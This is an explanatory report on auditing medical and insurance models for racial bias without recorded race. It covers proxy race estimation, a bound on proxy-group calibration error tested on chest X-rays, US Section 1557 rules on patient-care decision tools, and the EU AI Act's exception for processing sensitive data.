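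With the voters' own premiums, however, the gap by estimated race was $3.42, larger than the true one. The method made more errors in ZIP codes where one race predominates, and its errors were correlated with premiums. A likely explanation is that the method tends to label Black people White if they live in mostly White areas, where insurance is cheaper, so the people it labels Black come disproportionately from areas with higher premiums. For Asian and Hispanic voters, the estimated gaps were somewhat smaller than the true ones.

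After adjusting for age, sex and local income, poverty and unemployment, the gap for Black voters was still larger by estimated race ($2.27) than by stated race ($1.74). The distortion may be smaller in other data, because premiums in this study depended only on ZIP code, age and sex, and ZIP code also influenced the estimate of race. Still, an auditor cannot assume that estimated race understates a disparity.

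Xin and colleagues recommend treating such results as a reason to investigate, not as a measurement of discrimination. They also describe an alternative: a trusted third party holds the demographic data and makes the comparison, so the insurer never sees anyone's race.

### A limit on calibration error without recorded race

An auditor who cannot measure a group's calibration error may still be able to calculate how large it could be. Bharti, Clemens-Sewall and colleagues (2025), in *Multiaccuracy and Multicalibration via Proxy Groups*, study a criterion called multicalibration, which requires a model to be approximately calibrated in every one of a set of groups, including overlapping ones such as women, Black patients and Black women. They prove that

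calibration error in the true group ≤ calibration error in the estimated group + min(q, √(mq))

where q is the share of all people whom the proxy wrongly places inside or outside the group, and m is the model's mean squared error. Suppose the proxy is wrong for 2% of people, m is 0.10 and the calibration error in the estimated group is 0.01. The smaller of q and √(mq) is 0.02, so the error in the true group is at most 0.03.

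That limit allows large errors in small groups, because the definition averages a group's error over the whole population. If the group is a tenth of the population, a limit of 0.03 allows its members' predictions to be wrong by an average of 0.03/0.1, or 30 percentage points.

Bharti and colleagues tested the method on 127,118 chest X-rays, with models that detect fluid around the lungs. They estimated each patient's race and sex from the X-ray itself, so the audit used the same information that makes race hard to remove from images. For a decision tree, the highest limit in any of 14 groups was 0.42. They then repeatedly found the estimated group and prediction level with the largest error and changed those predictions to match the observed rate of disease, which reduced the limit to 0.13.

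Two better models had limits of 0.11 and 0.12 without any adjustment, so much of the improvement probably came from repairing a poor model. An overall limit of 0.13 is also uninformative for groups that make up less than 13% of patients, because a group's error by this definition can't be larger than its share of patients. The separate limit for each group is more useful, but calculating it requires knowing how often the proxy is wrong, so somebody still needs a sample of similar patients with recorded race.

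### US rules on patient-care decision tools

Section 1557 of the Affordable Care Act bans discrimination by race, colour, national origin, sex, age or disability in health programmes that receive federal money. The US Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) enforces the ban, and its current rule dates from 6 May 2024, according to the notice HHS (2026) prepared for the Federal Register. One section of the rule, 45 CFR 92.210, concerns "patient care decision support tools". The law firm Crowell & Moring explains in *HHS Applies Discrimination Prohibitions to Use of Automated and Non-Automated Patient Care* that these include paper flowcharts for triage as well as software, so an equation for kidney function qualifies.

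Under the rule, hospitals and other covered organisations must take steps to identify and reduce discrimination when they use such tools (The Salus Group, *HHS Issues New Rule to Strengthen Nondiscrimination Protections and Advance Health Care*). The duty to identify risks covers tools with inputs that measure race or another protected characteristic. Deleting race from a model does not usually end this duty, because most clinical models still use age or sex. A model that uses no protected characteristic directly could fall outside the duty, even if its other inputs reveal race, but the general ban on discrimination would still apply.

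The section was still in force for race as of the last official statement, on 1 June 2026. HHS announced then that it would continue to enforce the protections against discrimination by race, colour, national origin, age and disability. It would not enforce the parts of the 2024 rule that extended the ban on sex discrimination to gender identity, which a federal court had struck down in October 2025.

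Another change may matter more for audits. KFF's *HHS’s Elimination of Disparate Impact to Determine Discrimination* (2026) describes a new rule under which HHS no longer uses disparate impact to establish discrimination under Title VI, the civil rights law that bans racial discrimination in federally funded programmes. Disparate impact means unequal outcomes from a process that appears neutral, which is what an audit of a model without race usually finds. Section 1557 takes its ban on racial discrimination from Title VI, so the change may also weaken the legal force of such findings under 45 CFR 92.210.

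Hospitals have little guidance on which steps would satisfy the 2024 rule. While the rule was still a proposal, *Mitigating Racial And Ethnic Bias And Advancing Health Equity In Clinical Algorithms* (Cary, Zink and colleagues, 2023) reviewed 109 articles and found no agreement on a single best practice. Only three of the 16 frameworks it found had been tested in a real clinical setting, and only one article described a method of reducing bias that clinicians had used in practice.

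Hospitals should not rely on software certification to fill this gap. In October 2026, the federal programme that certifies health software dropped 14 criteria and revised seven to make certification easier (Vaidya, 2026, *ONC cuts health IT certification criteria in HTI-5 final rule*).

### The EU's permission to use sensitive data

European auditors face a more basic obstacle, because EU data protection law prohibits processing data on racial or ethnic origin unless a specific exception applies. Article 10(5) of the EU's 2024 AI Act contains such an exception, which allows providers of high-risk AI systems to process sensitive data when this is strictly necessary to detect and correct bias.

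To use the exception, the provider must show that other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not be good enough. It must also restrict and document access, keep the data from other parties, and delete them once it has corrected the bias or the retention period ends, whichever comes first. Deletion could make monitoring difficult, since an auditor would need the data again to check whether a disparity has returned. The exception permits the use of sensitive data but does not oblige patients to provide them, so a laboratory that has never recorded ethnicity would first have to find a lawful way to collect it.

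Under the original timetable, the rules for most high-risk systems were to apply from August 2026, and those for AI in regulated products such as medical devices from August 2027. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing these dates and extending the exception to other AI systems and to the organisations that use them. Anyone planning an audit under the exception will need to check its current wording and the date it applies to their system.
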